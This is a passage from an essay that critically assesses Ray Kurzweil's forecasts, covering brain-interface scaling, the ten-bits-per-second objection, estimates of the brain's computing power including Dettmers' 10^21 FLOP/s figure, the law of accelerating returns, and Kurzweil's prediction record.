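| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, electrodes | 5.2 years | 1,000 | 137 years |
| *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech*, rate held constant | 3.6 years | 1,000 | 95 years |
| *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, imaging | 1.6 years | 1 million (mice) | 26 years |

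To reach every neuron by 2045, the number of electrodes would have to double about every nine months.

Imaging looks much more promising, because it has already recorded about a million neurons in the mouse cortex and would reach 86 billion in the early 2050s if the trend continued. But the main method behind these numbers tracks calcium, which rises and falls more slowly than spikes, and the neurons first have to take up a fluorescent indicator. Brain tissue also scatters visible light within about 0.2 millimetres. The human neocortex is nearly 3 millimetres thick and much of it lies hidden in folds, so success at imaging the surface of a mouse's brain is weak evidence that we could image a whole human brain.

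None of these figures is a reliable forecast, because the calculation takes a trend of ten doublings, from one neuron to a thousand, and extends it by another 26. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) points out that "recording from N neurons" has come to mean different things as methods have multiplied, so the counts are not fully comparable either. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that no method has yet captured a whole brain at the level of single neurons and single spikes in any organism, and they expect single-cell recording in larger brains to remain limited for the foreseeable future.

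Kurzweil could reply that nanorobots are a different technology and need not follow the trend for electrodes. Martins and colleagues agree that existing techniques cannot be scaled up to the whole brain. This is a good reason to doubt that the link will take two centuries. But if progress with electrodes is no guide to progress with nanorobots, then Neuralink's progress is not evidence that nanorobots are on their way. Kurzweil also has no record of progress in nanorobots to extrapolate from, as he does with the falling price of computing.

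### Whether every neuron has to be connected

The merger may not need to reach every neuron, since Kurzweil talks of connecting the upper layers of the neocortex. One contact for each of the 300 million modules in his theory would take 18 doublings from today's thousand, or about 95 years at the 5.2-year rate. If connecting the top hundredth of the hierarchy were enough, it would take 3 million contacts, or about 60 years. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* projects a million neurons by 2045 under its accelerating model, which is within a factor of three of that number.

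Some evidence suggests that a partial connection can achieve a lot. A thousand electrodes are enough to control a cursor, although the cortex has more than 16 billion neurons. A healthy auditory nerve has some 30,000 fibres, but cochlear implants convey speech through about two dozen electrodes because the brain learns to interpret the cruder signal. Stevenson and Kording also found diminishing returns when they used the activity of some neurons to predict the spikes of others. In their small samples, each doubling of the number of neurons recorded improved accuracy by about the same amount. They expected accuracy to level off once most of the relevant neurons were recorded.

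However, movement and hearing are favourable cases. Many neurons in the motor cortex carry overlapping information about the same few muscles, so a sample of them represents the rest well. The memory of a particular person or an argument may depend on a small, scattered set of cells that a sample would mostly miss. A brain might learn to route such thoughts through whatever electrodes it had, much as it learns to use a cochlear implant. That would take practice, like learning to use a new organ, and would be slower and less certain than having more neocortex switched on.

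### The ten-bits-per-second objection

Even a perfect link between brain and computer might not make anyone think faster. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed how quickly people transmit information in tasks as different as typing, moving, perceiving and memorising. They usually found a rate of about 10 bits per second (Jiang 2026, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*). Martins and colleagues estimate a rate for the brain's synapses that is more than five thousand trillion times higher.

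The 10 bits measure how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. Hitting a key harder or blinking between keystrokes adds no bits, because the text stays the same. By the same measure, the Neuralink participants who typed 40 words per minute transmitted a little over 3 bits per second.

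Jiang explains the low figure by noting how much people do without consciously choosing it. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few decisions per second about which face to turn. Each turn also involves grip, balance, touch and dozens of muscles, but practised routines handle these, and the measure does not count them. If making decisions is the slow part, adding electrodes will make the connection more reliable but will not speed up the decisions. Zheng and Meister joke that an advanced Neuralink might eventually let people communicate about as fast as they can by phone.

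The low rate does not rule out faster thinking. All the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, and Jiang accepts that the brain might produce plans or ideas more quickly than that, though he doubts the difference is orders of magnitude. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume while the frequencies of the main brain rhythms hardly changed, possibly because muscles work at much the same speed in every species. This gives his doubt some support, but muscle speed would not limit thoughts that don't lead to movement.

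A second difficulty arises when an implant reads thoughts before the person has acted on them. A person may prepare several words but speak only one, and a sufficiently sensitive implant would detect them all. The user would then have to confirm the intended word, which is slow because it takes attention. Predictive software can reduce the number of confirmations, as it does on a phone keyboard, but each unchecked prediction makes it less clear whether the user or the software chose the words.

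The objection also applies to information going into the brain. Martins and colleagues suggest that a complex skill such as playing the piano might one day be "injected", shortening the years of practice. Jiang replies that a pianist's skill is fitted to one body, so a pattern copied from one player's cortex would have to match the recipient's hands, muscles, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. He thinks stimulation could speed up learning but not replace it. His argument is convincing for physical skills, but he sets aside purely factual knowledge, which is much of what Kurzweil hopes people will download.

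Kurzweil's best answer is that he wants to add more neocortex, not to speed up a person's output. Parts of the neocortex already exchange an enormous amount of data. About 200 million fibres connect the two halves of the brain, yet people type at only 10 bits per second. A connection to the cloud could likewise carry a great deal of data and improve a person's thinking without changing how fast he or she acts.

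A merged mind might be far more intelligent than an ordinary one while still producing 10 bits per second. In chess, for example, a player who picks one of 30 legal moves conveys about 5 bits, whether they are a beginner or a world champion, but the champion chooses much better moves.

But the same example weakens the case for nanorobots. If the best move is only 5 bits, a chess program can send it to a phone, and the player can read it in a second. A fast link would be useful only if people needed the machine's intermediate steps in their own thinking, for instance to understand why the move was best. Nobody has tested whether a brain could use those steps.

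## How Kurzweil calculated the brain's computing power and dated its arrival

Kurzweil's first estimate of the brain's computing power is a single multiplication, which he published in an essay and used again in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil, in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, assumed about 100 billion neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each, and supposed that every connection performs about 200 calculations per second:

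10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections = 10^14 connections
10^14 connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10^16 calculations per second

He compared the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a computer of the time that simulated neurons directly in its circuits. It could handle 128 million connections per second, which made it about 150 million times slower.

Kurzweil's counts of neurons and connections are close to the usual estimates, but his figure of 200 calculations per second for each connection is much less certain. He assumes that every connection is active all the time, although most neurons are silent most of the time. If the average connection carried one signal per second, the same method would give 10^14 calculations per second. He also counts whatever happens at a connection as one calculation. If it took ten, the answer would be ten times higher.

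### Scaling up from the parts machines can imitate

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil instead looked for parts of the brain whose work a program could already do about as well, noted how much computing power the program needed, and scaled that figure up to the whole brain. He did not have to decide what a synapse computes, because only the quality of the program's results mattered.

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, chose the retina because scientists understand it unusually well and robot-vision programs perform similar operations. In Kurzweil's account, the retina checks about a million small regions of the image for edges and movement, making ten million detections per second in total. From his experience with robot vision, Moravec estimated that a computer needs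 about 100 instructions for each detection, or 10^9 instructions per second for the whole retina. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retinal tissue that does this processing, which gives 7.5 × 10^13 instructions per second for the brain. Moravec himself used a ratio of 100,000 and got 10^14.

Kurzweil took another estimate from Lloyd Watts, whose group builds software models of human hearing. Watts calculated that a program needs 10^11 calculations per second to locate a sound as well as a person does, partly by measuring the delay between when it reaches one ear and when it reaches the other. The brain regions that do this contain at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain would need up to a thousand times as many calculations per second. Kurzweil's last example was a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which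 took about 10,000 calculations per second for each neuron.

| Part imitated | Calculations per second | Scaled up by | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge and motion detection in the retina | 10^9 | weight (× 75,000) | about 10^14 |
| Locating sounds | 10^11 | share of neurons (× 1,000) | about 10^14 |
| 10,000 neurons of the cerebellum | 10^8 | number of neurons (× 10^7) | about 10^15 |

Kurzweil took the agreement between these results as a sign that they were about right, but the agreement depends partly on how he scaled each one up. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of Kurzweil's latest book, puts three quarters of the brain's neurons in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume. On those figures, the cerebellum alone would need 7.5 × 10^14 calculations per second. Scaling up by volume, much as Moravec scaled up the retina by weight,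 gives 7.5 × 10^15 for the whole brain, more than seven times what Kurzweil got from the same simulation.

The estimates could also all be wrong in the same direction. They come from regions that handle sensation and movement, where engineers can identify what the tissue does and check whether a program does the same. Nobody could do this in 2005 for the regions that handle planning or language. If those regions do more computing per gram, or if the retina does more than detect edges and movement, the true figure is higher. It could also be lower, since the programs may have used more computation than necessary.

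Kurzweil allowed for some of this by adopting a "more conservative figure" of 10^16, which is 10 to 100 times the results in the table. The figure is half his 1999 estimate, so the change of method made little difference to the number he used.

### The higher figure for copying a person

The 10^16 estimate is for a machine that can do what people do. Copying a particular person, including their memories and personality, might require simulating individual neurons in detail, for which Kurzweil estimated 10^19. He started again from 10^14 connections. Each can reset in five milliseconds, so it can pass on up to 200 signals per second, for a total of about 10^16 per second. He then allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture the complicated responses of dendrites and other parts of the neuron.

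In 1999 Kurzweil had allowed one calculation for the same event. A thousandfold difference in the result therefore comes from a judgement about how much of a neuron's behaviour matters. Kurzweil did not think such errors were important for his forecast. He wrote that if his estimate for the brain were a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come about eight years later. The delay would be fifteen years if the estimate were a million times too low, and twenty-one years if it were a billion times too low.

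These short delays depend on his assumption in 2005 that computing would improve faster and faster. If it instead doubled steadily every sixteen months, as he now estimates, the delays would be about 13, 27 and 40 years.

The review *Will our children become cyborgs?* reports that Kurzweil's 2024 book lowers his estimate of the brain's computing power to 10^14 calculations per second, but gives no reason for the change. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay, instead says he has consistently used 10^16. If the review is right, Kurzweil has dropped the safety margin he added in 2005 and returned to the bottom of his original range. According to the review, he adds that if 10^14 proves too low, computers will soon be able to simulate even the protein activity in every neuron.

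### The law of accelerating returns

To turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date, Kurzweil needs to know how fast computing gets cheaper. He bases this on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argued that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present. His 2024 book defines the law as the tendency of information technologies to get exponentially cheaper "because each advance makes it easier to design the next stage". For computing, the law implies that the number of calculations per second per dollar grows exponentially.

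He put the argument into equations in an appendix to the 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V:

V = c₁W
dW/dt = c₂V

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Anything that grows at a rate proportional to its size grows exponentially, so knowledge and computing power both do. Kurzweil then adds the money spent on computing, which he assumes also grows exponentially. More money means more people and machines working on the next improvement, so the doubling time gets shorter, which he calls double exponential growth.

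The conclusion assumes that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge. If improvements instead get harder to find, the rate of knowledge growth might rise only with the square root of computing power. Ignoring the extra money, the same equations then make knowledge grow roughly with the square of time, which is far slower than exponential growth. *Halfway to the Singularity* makes a similar point, that progress speeds up only if capabilities accumulate faster than difficulties do. Evidence that growth has accelerated must come from the price record, because the equations only describe how it could happen.

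In Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, Kurzweil writes that computer speed per unit cost doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the end of the 1990s. The growth continued as the hardware changed from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil uses this history to answer people who point out that transistors cannot shrink forever. He expects another technology to take over, probably three-dimensional chips.

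The evidence is weaker when he extends the law to technology in general. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* criticizes him for choosing examples that fit, and readers who commented on the review listed many that don't, including nuclear power, drug discovery and construction costs. One noted that the speed record for crewed aircraft dated from 1976. Overall productivity does not fit either. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, it grew by 112 percent in the United States between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. None of this refutes the narrower claim about computing, which is the one his hardware dates depend on.

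Even for computing, Kurzweil now describes a different trend. In 2005 he reported a shrinking doubling time, which makes the line on a logarithmic chart curve upwards. In 2024 he told Science Friday that price-performance is "a straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means a constant doubling time. The review *Will our children become cyborgs?* fits a line to most of the new chart and finds one doubling every 18.4 months over eighty years. This rate is still remarkable, but it is slower than the one he reported in 2005.

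### From a $1,000 brain to 2029

Kurzweil usually asks how much computing $1,000 will buy. In the appendix he fitted a curve to twentieth-century machines, which works out as

calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023 the exponent comes to 16, so $1,000 would buy one brain's worth of computing that year. In the main text he read 2025 from his chart, then moved the date up to "around 2020" by counting two extra sources of computing. Chips designed for one repetitive job could do it up to a thousand times more cheaply than general-purpose processors. People could also use other computers' spare time over the internet, where he thought at least 99 percent of capacity went unused.

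Kurzweil wrote that the software would take about a decade longer than the hardware, which moves the date from around 2020 to around 2030, in line with his forecast for the Turing test. He based this estimate on his view that knowledge of the brain is growing exponentially. AI Impacts points out that he never measures this progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so his argument does not establish that the software will be ready in time.

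Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was much more accurate. In 2005 he predicted that the fastest would reach 10^16 calculations per second early in the 2010s. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 FLOP/s in 2011, which by his estimate gave one machine as much computing power as the brain.

### How he arrived at 2045

The calculation for 2045 compares all the computers made in a year with all the brains on Earth. AI Impacts' reconstruction has a few main steps:

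1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
2. By then the world will spend $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion purchases of $1,000.
3. Each year's new computers will therefore perform 10^26 calculations per second.
4. Ten billion people at 10^16 each also make 10^26, so a year's production will equal all human brains.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's production will be a billion times all human brains.

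Kurzweil places the Singularity at the last step. He rules out the early 2030s because he expects that machine intelligence will not yet have expanded human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching all of humanity would not already be disruptive. It suggests that a billionfold advantage might, at most, mark a time by which something disruptive should have happened. *Halfway to the Singularity* also notes that he never explains why he chose a billion over a million or a trillion.

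The choice has a large effect on the date. The table applies different thresholds to Kurzweil's appendix curve, with spending fixed at $1 trillion a year:

| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Year |
|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2042 |
| A billion times | 2049 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

The calculation therefore supports any date across about three decades, depending on how much computing one considers transformative. Kurzweil had given a rough date before he published this threshold, in *The Singularity*, an interview at age 53. He expected machines to overtake humanity's combined computing power around 2030 and placed the Singularity "somewhere right before the middle of the 21st century".

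The table also shows an inconsistency in the 2005 book. The appendix curve reaches the billionfold threshold in 2049, but in the main text Kurzweil reaches it in 2045 by assuming extremely fast growth. Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations per second between about 2032 and 2045 takes thirty doublings, or one every five months. He thought that specialised chips and borrowed computers might raise the starting figure to 10^20, which would still leave twenty doublings, or one every eight months.

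Progress along the straight line he now draws would take much longer. If price-performance doubled every sixteen months from the level he reports for 2023, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 calculations per second until the mid-2070s. If the brain needs only 10^14, the billionfold threshold is a hundred times lower, but the date is still in the mid-2060s. Spending ten times as much would save only about four years.

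AI Impacts also mentions some smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. He compares all existing brains with the computers made in one year, when he should count all the computers in use, though this matters little if computers last only a few years. He also argues that machines will be better than brains of equal computing power because they have perfect memories and can always run at full capacity, but these advantages alone would not make them better overall.

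Kurzweil still gives 2045 as the date, but he no longer derives it this way. He now equates the Singularity with the human-machine merger, so the date depends on when people can connect their brains to computers and how fast the machine part of their intelligence grows after that.

### What $1,000 has actually bought

Kurzweil's own data show that hardware has fallen short of his forecasts. The latest figure he gave Science Friday was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10^14 for $1,000. The appendix curve gave about 10^16 for 2023, more than seventy times that figure. At sixteen months per doubling, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second around 2031.

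In Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil gives a larger figure of half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. On both occasions he said that computing had improved 75-quadrillionfold since 1939. Only the larger figure fits that claim, since 135 billion would make the improvement about 19-quadrillionfold. At half a trillion per dollar, $1,000 buys 5 × 10^14 calculations per second, a twentieth of his 2005 estimate for the brain.

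The most recent points on his chart are also not quite comparable with the earlier ones. According to *Will our children become cyborgs?*, they represent Google's Tensor Processing Units, chips specialised for AI that customers can rent but not buy. Kurzweil had to convert the rent into a purchase price, and the result depends on how he did it.

A buyer with $1,000 could instead choose a graphics card, which many people use to run AI at home. Nvidia launched its RTX 3080 at $699 in September 2020. By the company's specifications, it performs about 30 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, which hold roughly seven decimal digits, and 476 trillion on 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. The RTX 5080, launched at $999 in January 2025, performs 56 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers and 900 trillion on 4-bit numbers.

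| For $1,000, at launch prices | 32-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 × 10^13 | 7 × 10^14 |
| 2025 | 6 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^14 |

Measured against 10^16, the forecast for 2020 failed by a factor of about 15 with 4-bit numbers and more than 200 with 32-bit numbers. The 2025 card was still 11 times too slow, even with 4-bit numbers. The appendix curve gives 10^17 for 2026, about a hundred times the 2025 card's 4-bit speed.

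If the brain needs only 10^14 FLOP/s, whether Kurzweil's forecast came true depends on the precision of the arithmetic. At 32 bits, $1,000 bought less than half a brain's worth of computing power in 2020 and a little over half in 2025. At 4 bits, it bought seven brains' worth in 2020 and nine in 2025, so Kurzweil could say that his forecast came true on time. Moravec could say the same with better reason, because he used 10^14 from the start. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that the necessary hardware would be available in cheap machines in the 2020s.

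There is a reasonable case for counting low-precision operations, since many trained AI models still work well when their connection strengths are rounded to a few bits, and synapses are probably not precise to seven digits. But a trend should count the same kind of operation throughout, because if precision falls along the chart, part of the rise comes from doing easier arithmetic. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers raises the score of either card sixteenfold, equal to more than five years of progress at Kurzweil's rate.

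At a fixed precision, the newer card offers only about a third more computing per dollar than the older one. If computing per dollar had doubled every sixteen months, as Kurzweil calculated, it would have grown ninefold in that time. Two graphics cards are a small sample, and their launch prices reflect what Nvidia thought gamers would pay as well as what the cards cost to make. Still, they suggest that progress for ordinary buyers has recently been much slower than Kurzweil's chart implies.

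### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Kurzweil's 1999 book predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second in 2009, according to Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray*. His estimate for the brain was 20,000 times higher. Some press accounts instead say that in 1999 he tied human-level AI to a machine capable of a trillion calculations per second.

Whether that prediction came true depends on whether the graphics card counts toward a computer's speed. In 2008 AMD began selling a graphics card, the Radeon HD 4870, for about $300 and rated it at 1.2 trillion FLOP/s. The main processor in a typical PC was less than a tenth as fast. Counting the card makes the prediction correct, but most programs could not use it, which is a reason to leave it out.

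Disagreements of this kind help to explain why Kurzweil grades his predictions so much more favourably than anyone else does. His figure of 86 percent, or about 127 predictions, includes those he considered nearly right. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong organised volunteers from LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss reasoning and AI, to grade the predictions independently. *Halfway to the Singularity* recounts that in late 2012 they examined 172 of Kurzweil's 1999 claims about the following ten years. They judged 42 percent true and 46 percent false, and found the rest too vague to assess. In 2020 they graded 105 of his claims about 2019 and judged 24 percent true and 67 percent false.

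The volunteers' results deserve more weight than Kurzweil's own, because they had less at stake. A score of 42 percent is also better than it sounds, because many of the predictions were specific and random guesses about technology ten years ahead would probably do much worse. For example, Kurzweil predicted that most purchases of music, books and games would no longer involve a physical object. He did worse on predictions that depended on people changing their habits, such as the prediction that they would create most of their text by speaking to a computer.

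The volunteers also found that many predictions for 2009 that were still false in 2012 had come true by 2020. *Halfway to the Singularity* concludes that Kurzweil usually gets the direction right but expects change too soon. Getting the direction right helps an inventor choose what to work on, but the forecasts for 2029 and 2045 are mostly about timing, so his record gives less reason to rely on them.

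His predictions about ageing have slipped the most clearly. In his interview at 53, around 2001, he said that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that by 2024 he expected diligent people to reach that point around 2029, about 18 years later than he had said in the interview. In 2009 he also claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty, which does not seem to have happened.

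## The objection that the estimates ignore the structure of neurons

In his 1999 estimate, Kurzweil counted each signal that arrives at a synapse as one calculation. This treats a neuron as a simple adder, like the artificial neurons used in AI. But a real neuron's dendrites can combine signals in ways that addition can't reproduce, and the proteins and genes inside the cell change how it responds over seconds, minutes and days. If all of this contributes to thought, counting synapses and spikes leaves out most of the brain's computation, and a computer that reached Kurzweil's figure would still compute far less than a brain.

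Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made this case against Kurzweil in a 2015 blog post. He estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP/s, or 100,000 times Kurzweil's usual figure of 10^16, and concluded that a singularity this century is unlikely.

The higher figure alone would not support that conclusion. At the rate of progress Kurzweil now reports, it would delay the $1,000 brain by about 22 years, from around 2031 to 2053. To rule out the whole century, Dettmers also has to argue that hardware will soon stop improving.

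### What a dendrite can do

When a signal reaches a synapse, charged particles flow into the dendrite and change its voltage. The effect is usually small and fades on the way to the cell body. But if enough neighbouring synapses receive signals at about the same time, the voltage in that branch can cross the branch's own threshold. Channels in the membrane then open and let in more charge, so the branch produces a spike before the cell body responds. This dendritic spike may reach the cell body and make the whole neuron fire. It may also make nearby branches more excitable, so that the neuron fires a moment later. Occasionally, it may prevent the neuron from firing.

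Suppose a neuron has two branches and fires when its cell body receives 10 units of input. Each active synapse normally contributes 1 unit, but a branch with four active synapses produces a dendritic spike worth 10. Four signals on the same branch therefore make the neuron fire. Two signals on each branch deliver only 4 units, so it does not fire. An adder with equal connection strengths would respond the same way in both cases, because it receives four signals each time. To copy the neuron, a program needs one node for each branch and another to combine their outputs, so it becomes a small two-layer network.

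Dendritic spikes seem to be common in living animals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes recordings in which dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies. The experimenters suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses. The brain has little energy to spare, so if they are right, the spikes probably do something useful. But many other findings about dendrites come from tissue kept alive in a dish, and some of the effects require input patterns that may be rare in a working brain.

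### Comparing a neuron with a convolutional network

Dettmers compares a single neuron to a convolutional network, a type of artificial neural network used to recognise images. The network slides a small grid of connection strengths, called a filter, across the image and calculates how well each patch matches the filter. In a later step, called max-pooling, it keeps only the strongest match in each neighbourhood, so it can still recognise a cat that has moved by a few pixels.

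He matches each step in the neuron to a counterpart in a convolutional network. Charge spreading through the dendrites acts as the filter. A dendritic spike resembles max-pooling because it raises neighbouring branches towards the level of the strongest one. Neurons sometimes fail to fire even when their input is strong enough, which he compares to dropout, a training method that switches off units at random. He concludes that one neuron is about as complex as a convolutional network with two convolutional layers.

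This is a good argument that neurons do more than add, but we can infer little from it about how much computing they do. Max-pooling is one of the least demanding steps in a convolutional network, since it only compares a few numbers. Most of the computation comes from applying the filter at thousands of positions in the image, which a neuron doesn't need to do because its synapses stay in place.

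Dettmers thinks a neuron's proteins and genes make it even more complex. A chemical signal at a synapse can start a chain of reactions that switches on a gene. The cell then makes a new protein and adds it to the synapse, which changes how the synapse responds in future. He compares this to a network in which every unit can download and install new software for its current task. A human cell contains about 10 billion proteins. Scientists often know where such a chain of reactions begins and ends, but not the steps between.

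He also criticises Kurzweil for relying on the neuroscience of 2005. He writes that knowledge of the brain doubles about every year, so Kurzweil had less than 1 percent of what was known a decade later. Even if that is right, new knowledge can lower an estimate as well as raise it, and measurements of how often neurons fire have lowered the estimate of the brain's computing power.

### The calculation behind 10^21

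Dettmers gets his figure from the following multiplication:

8.6 × 10^10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5) ≈ 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The brain has 8.6 × 10^10 neurons, and he assumes that each one processes its inputs 200 times a second. The first bracket is the input to one neuron, from 10,000 synapses over five time steps. The second is the filter, which covers 250 dendritic branches, also over five time steps. He chose five steps because people take roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds to recognise an object, which is two to six frames of ordinary video. Multiplying the brackets gives 62.5 million operations each time a neuron processes its inputs, or 12.5 billion FLOP/s per neuron.

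He calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out a long list of processes:

- signals that travel backwards from the cell body into the dendrites, which he thinks might almost double the total;
- processing in the endings of axons and in the tiny spines on which many synapses sit;
- the shape of the dendritic tree;
- electrical synapses, and synapses that connect to axons or cell bodies instead of dendrites;
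- proteins and gene regulation;
- glial cells, which may also process information;
- learning.

But leaving things out produces a lower bound only if the things he does count are not too high, and several of them are.

### Checking the terms

A rate of 200 spikes per second is far above what neuroscientists measure. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second for short periods, but Carlsmith reports that averages in living animals usually lie between 0.01 and 10. The body's energy supply also limits how often neurons can fire. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the human cortex fire about 0.16 times per second on average. He calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 would use more than the whole body. At 200, the cortex would need roughly fifteen times the body's energy supply.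 Kurzweil's 1999 estimate also assumes a firing rate that is far too high.

A defender of the calculation could say that 200 is the number of times per second a computer should update its model of each neuron, whether or not the neuron fires. That would be reasonable, since each step would last five milliseconds. But at one spike per second, each synapse receives a signal in only one of those 200 steps, so the program can skip nearly all the synapses in each step. The steps would also no longer match the ones in the brackets, which Dettmers based on video frames lasting about 33 milliseconds.

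His synapse count is also inconsistent with his other figures. He puts the total in an adult brain at about 10 trillion, but 86 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each would have 860 trillion.

The formula's largest error is multiplying the 10,000 synapses by the 250 branches, which counts a separate calculation for every pairing even though each synapse sits on only one branch. A program can add up the signals on each branch and then combine the 250 totals, which takes about 10,250 operations rather than 2.5 million. Distant branches influence one another, but a program can usually summarise that influence in a few numbers, such as the voltage a branch passes on, without tracking each of its synapses.

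Dettmers multiplies because he models the dendrites as a convolution, which applies a filter to every part of the input. He correctly points out that convolution also describes how particles spread from a source into their surroundings, but particles mostly affect what is near them, and his filter covers the entire dendritic tree.

His treatment of time has a similar problem. He multiplies by five to account for the recent history of the synapses, and by five again for that of the branches. But a program can store the current state of each branch and, at each step, reduce it slightly and add any new input. It doesn't have to go back through the history, just as a bank can update a balance without rereading earlier transactions.

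The table shows how these corrections change his total, still assuming 86 billion neurons and 200 steps per second. The last row assumes that each synapse receives one signal per second.

| Method | Operations per neuron, each step | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Original formula | 62,500,000 | 10^21 |
| Adding synapses and branches, with a stored state | 10,250 | 2 × 10^17 |
| Also skipping silent synapses | 300 | 5 × 10^15 |

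The total falls by a factor of between 6,000 and 200,000, depending on how much the program saves by skipping synapses. Neither of the lower rows is a good estimate for the brain. One operation per branch is probably too few, and if each branch needed 100 operations at every step, the last row would rise to 4 × 10^17. The saving also requires hardware that can skip silent synapses, and much of today's AI hardware spends time multiplying by zero. But the corrections show that the figure of 10^21 comes mostly from how Dettmers combined his numbers and depends little on any measurement of dendrites.

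His own figures for the cerebellum make this especially clear. He gives each Purkinje cell there, by far the most complex type of neuron in the brain, about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites with ten branches each. There are only about 100 million of these cells, or about one neuron in 860, but by his method they would perform 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly half of his total for the brain. If the program adds the synapses and branches and stores the state, the same cells need about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

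### How much the dendrites add

Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect dendrites to add only moderately to the computation required. He credits it to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Dendrites form a tree, so the number of places where branches can transform their signals cannot exceed the number of inputs. Consider a neuron with 1,000 inputs, where each addition takes 1 FLOP and each threshold takes 10. A simple adder needs 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own threshold, raises this to 1,120, so the neuron can do far more interesting things with 11 percent more computation. Even with a branch for every input, it would need only about eleven times as much computation as the adder.

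However, this comparison assumes that the program updates every synapse at every step. If synapses need computation only when a signal arrives, while branches need constant updating, the branches can account for most of the operations. In the last row of the table, they account for 250 of the 300. Carlsmith accepts that a hundred or a thousand extra dendritic calculations per neuron could in this way raise an estimate a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

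Experiments suggest that adding a few units to a simplified model of a neuron makes it much more accurate. In a 2003 study by Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues, a network with one layer explained 82 percent of the variation in the responses of a neuron simulated in detail. Adding a second layer, so that the network treated the neuron's branches separately, raised this to 94 percent.

### Imitating a single neuron

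Three neuroscientists, David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, later obtained a result that supports Dettmers better than his own formula does. They took a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the cortex and trained an artificial network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when the neuron would fire. Their network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith worked out the cost from a preprint of the study. The network performs about 10 million multiplications, and as many additions, for every millisecond of the neuron's activity:

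10^7 × 2 × 1,000 = 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron
2 × 10^10 × 10^11 neurons = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain

This is about twice the total in the blog post, and it does not depend on multiplying synapses by branches.

The researchers also traced most of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, which are channels at the synapse that open only under certain conditions and stay open for a relatively long time. When they removed the currents through these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units could predict the neuron's behaviour. The electrical activity of dendrites therefore does make a neuron harder to imitate, as Dettmers says.

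But the study showed only that seven layers were enough. Its authors thought a smaller network might also work, and they published their data so that others could look for one. The original network had about 10 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) presented a model, ELM, that reached the same standard with 53,000 parameters. A version with separate branches passed it with 8,104.

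The branch version adds up the signals on each of 45 branches and feeds the totals into a small network. The network uses them to update about 20 memory values, which fade at different rates, and the model predicts from these values whether the neuron will fire. The model thus adds signals within branches before combining them and stores their history in the memory values, as the corrections to the formula require. It still imitated the neuron accurately, which is good evidence that these two simplifications don't lose much.

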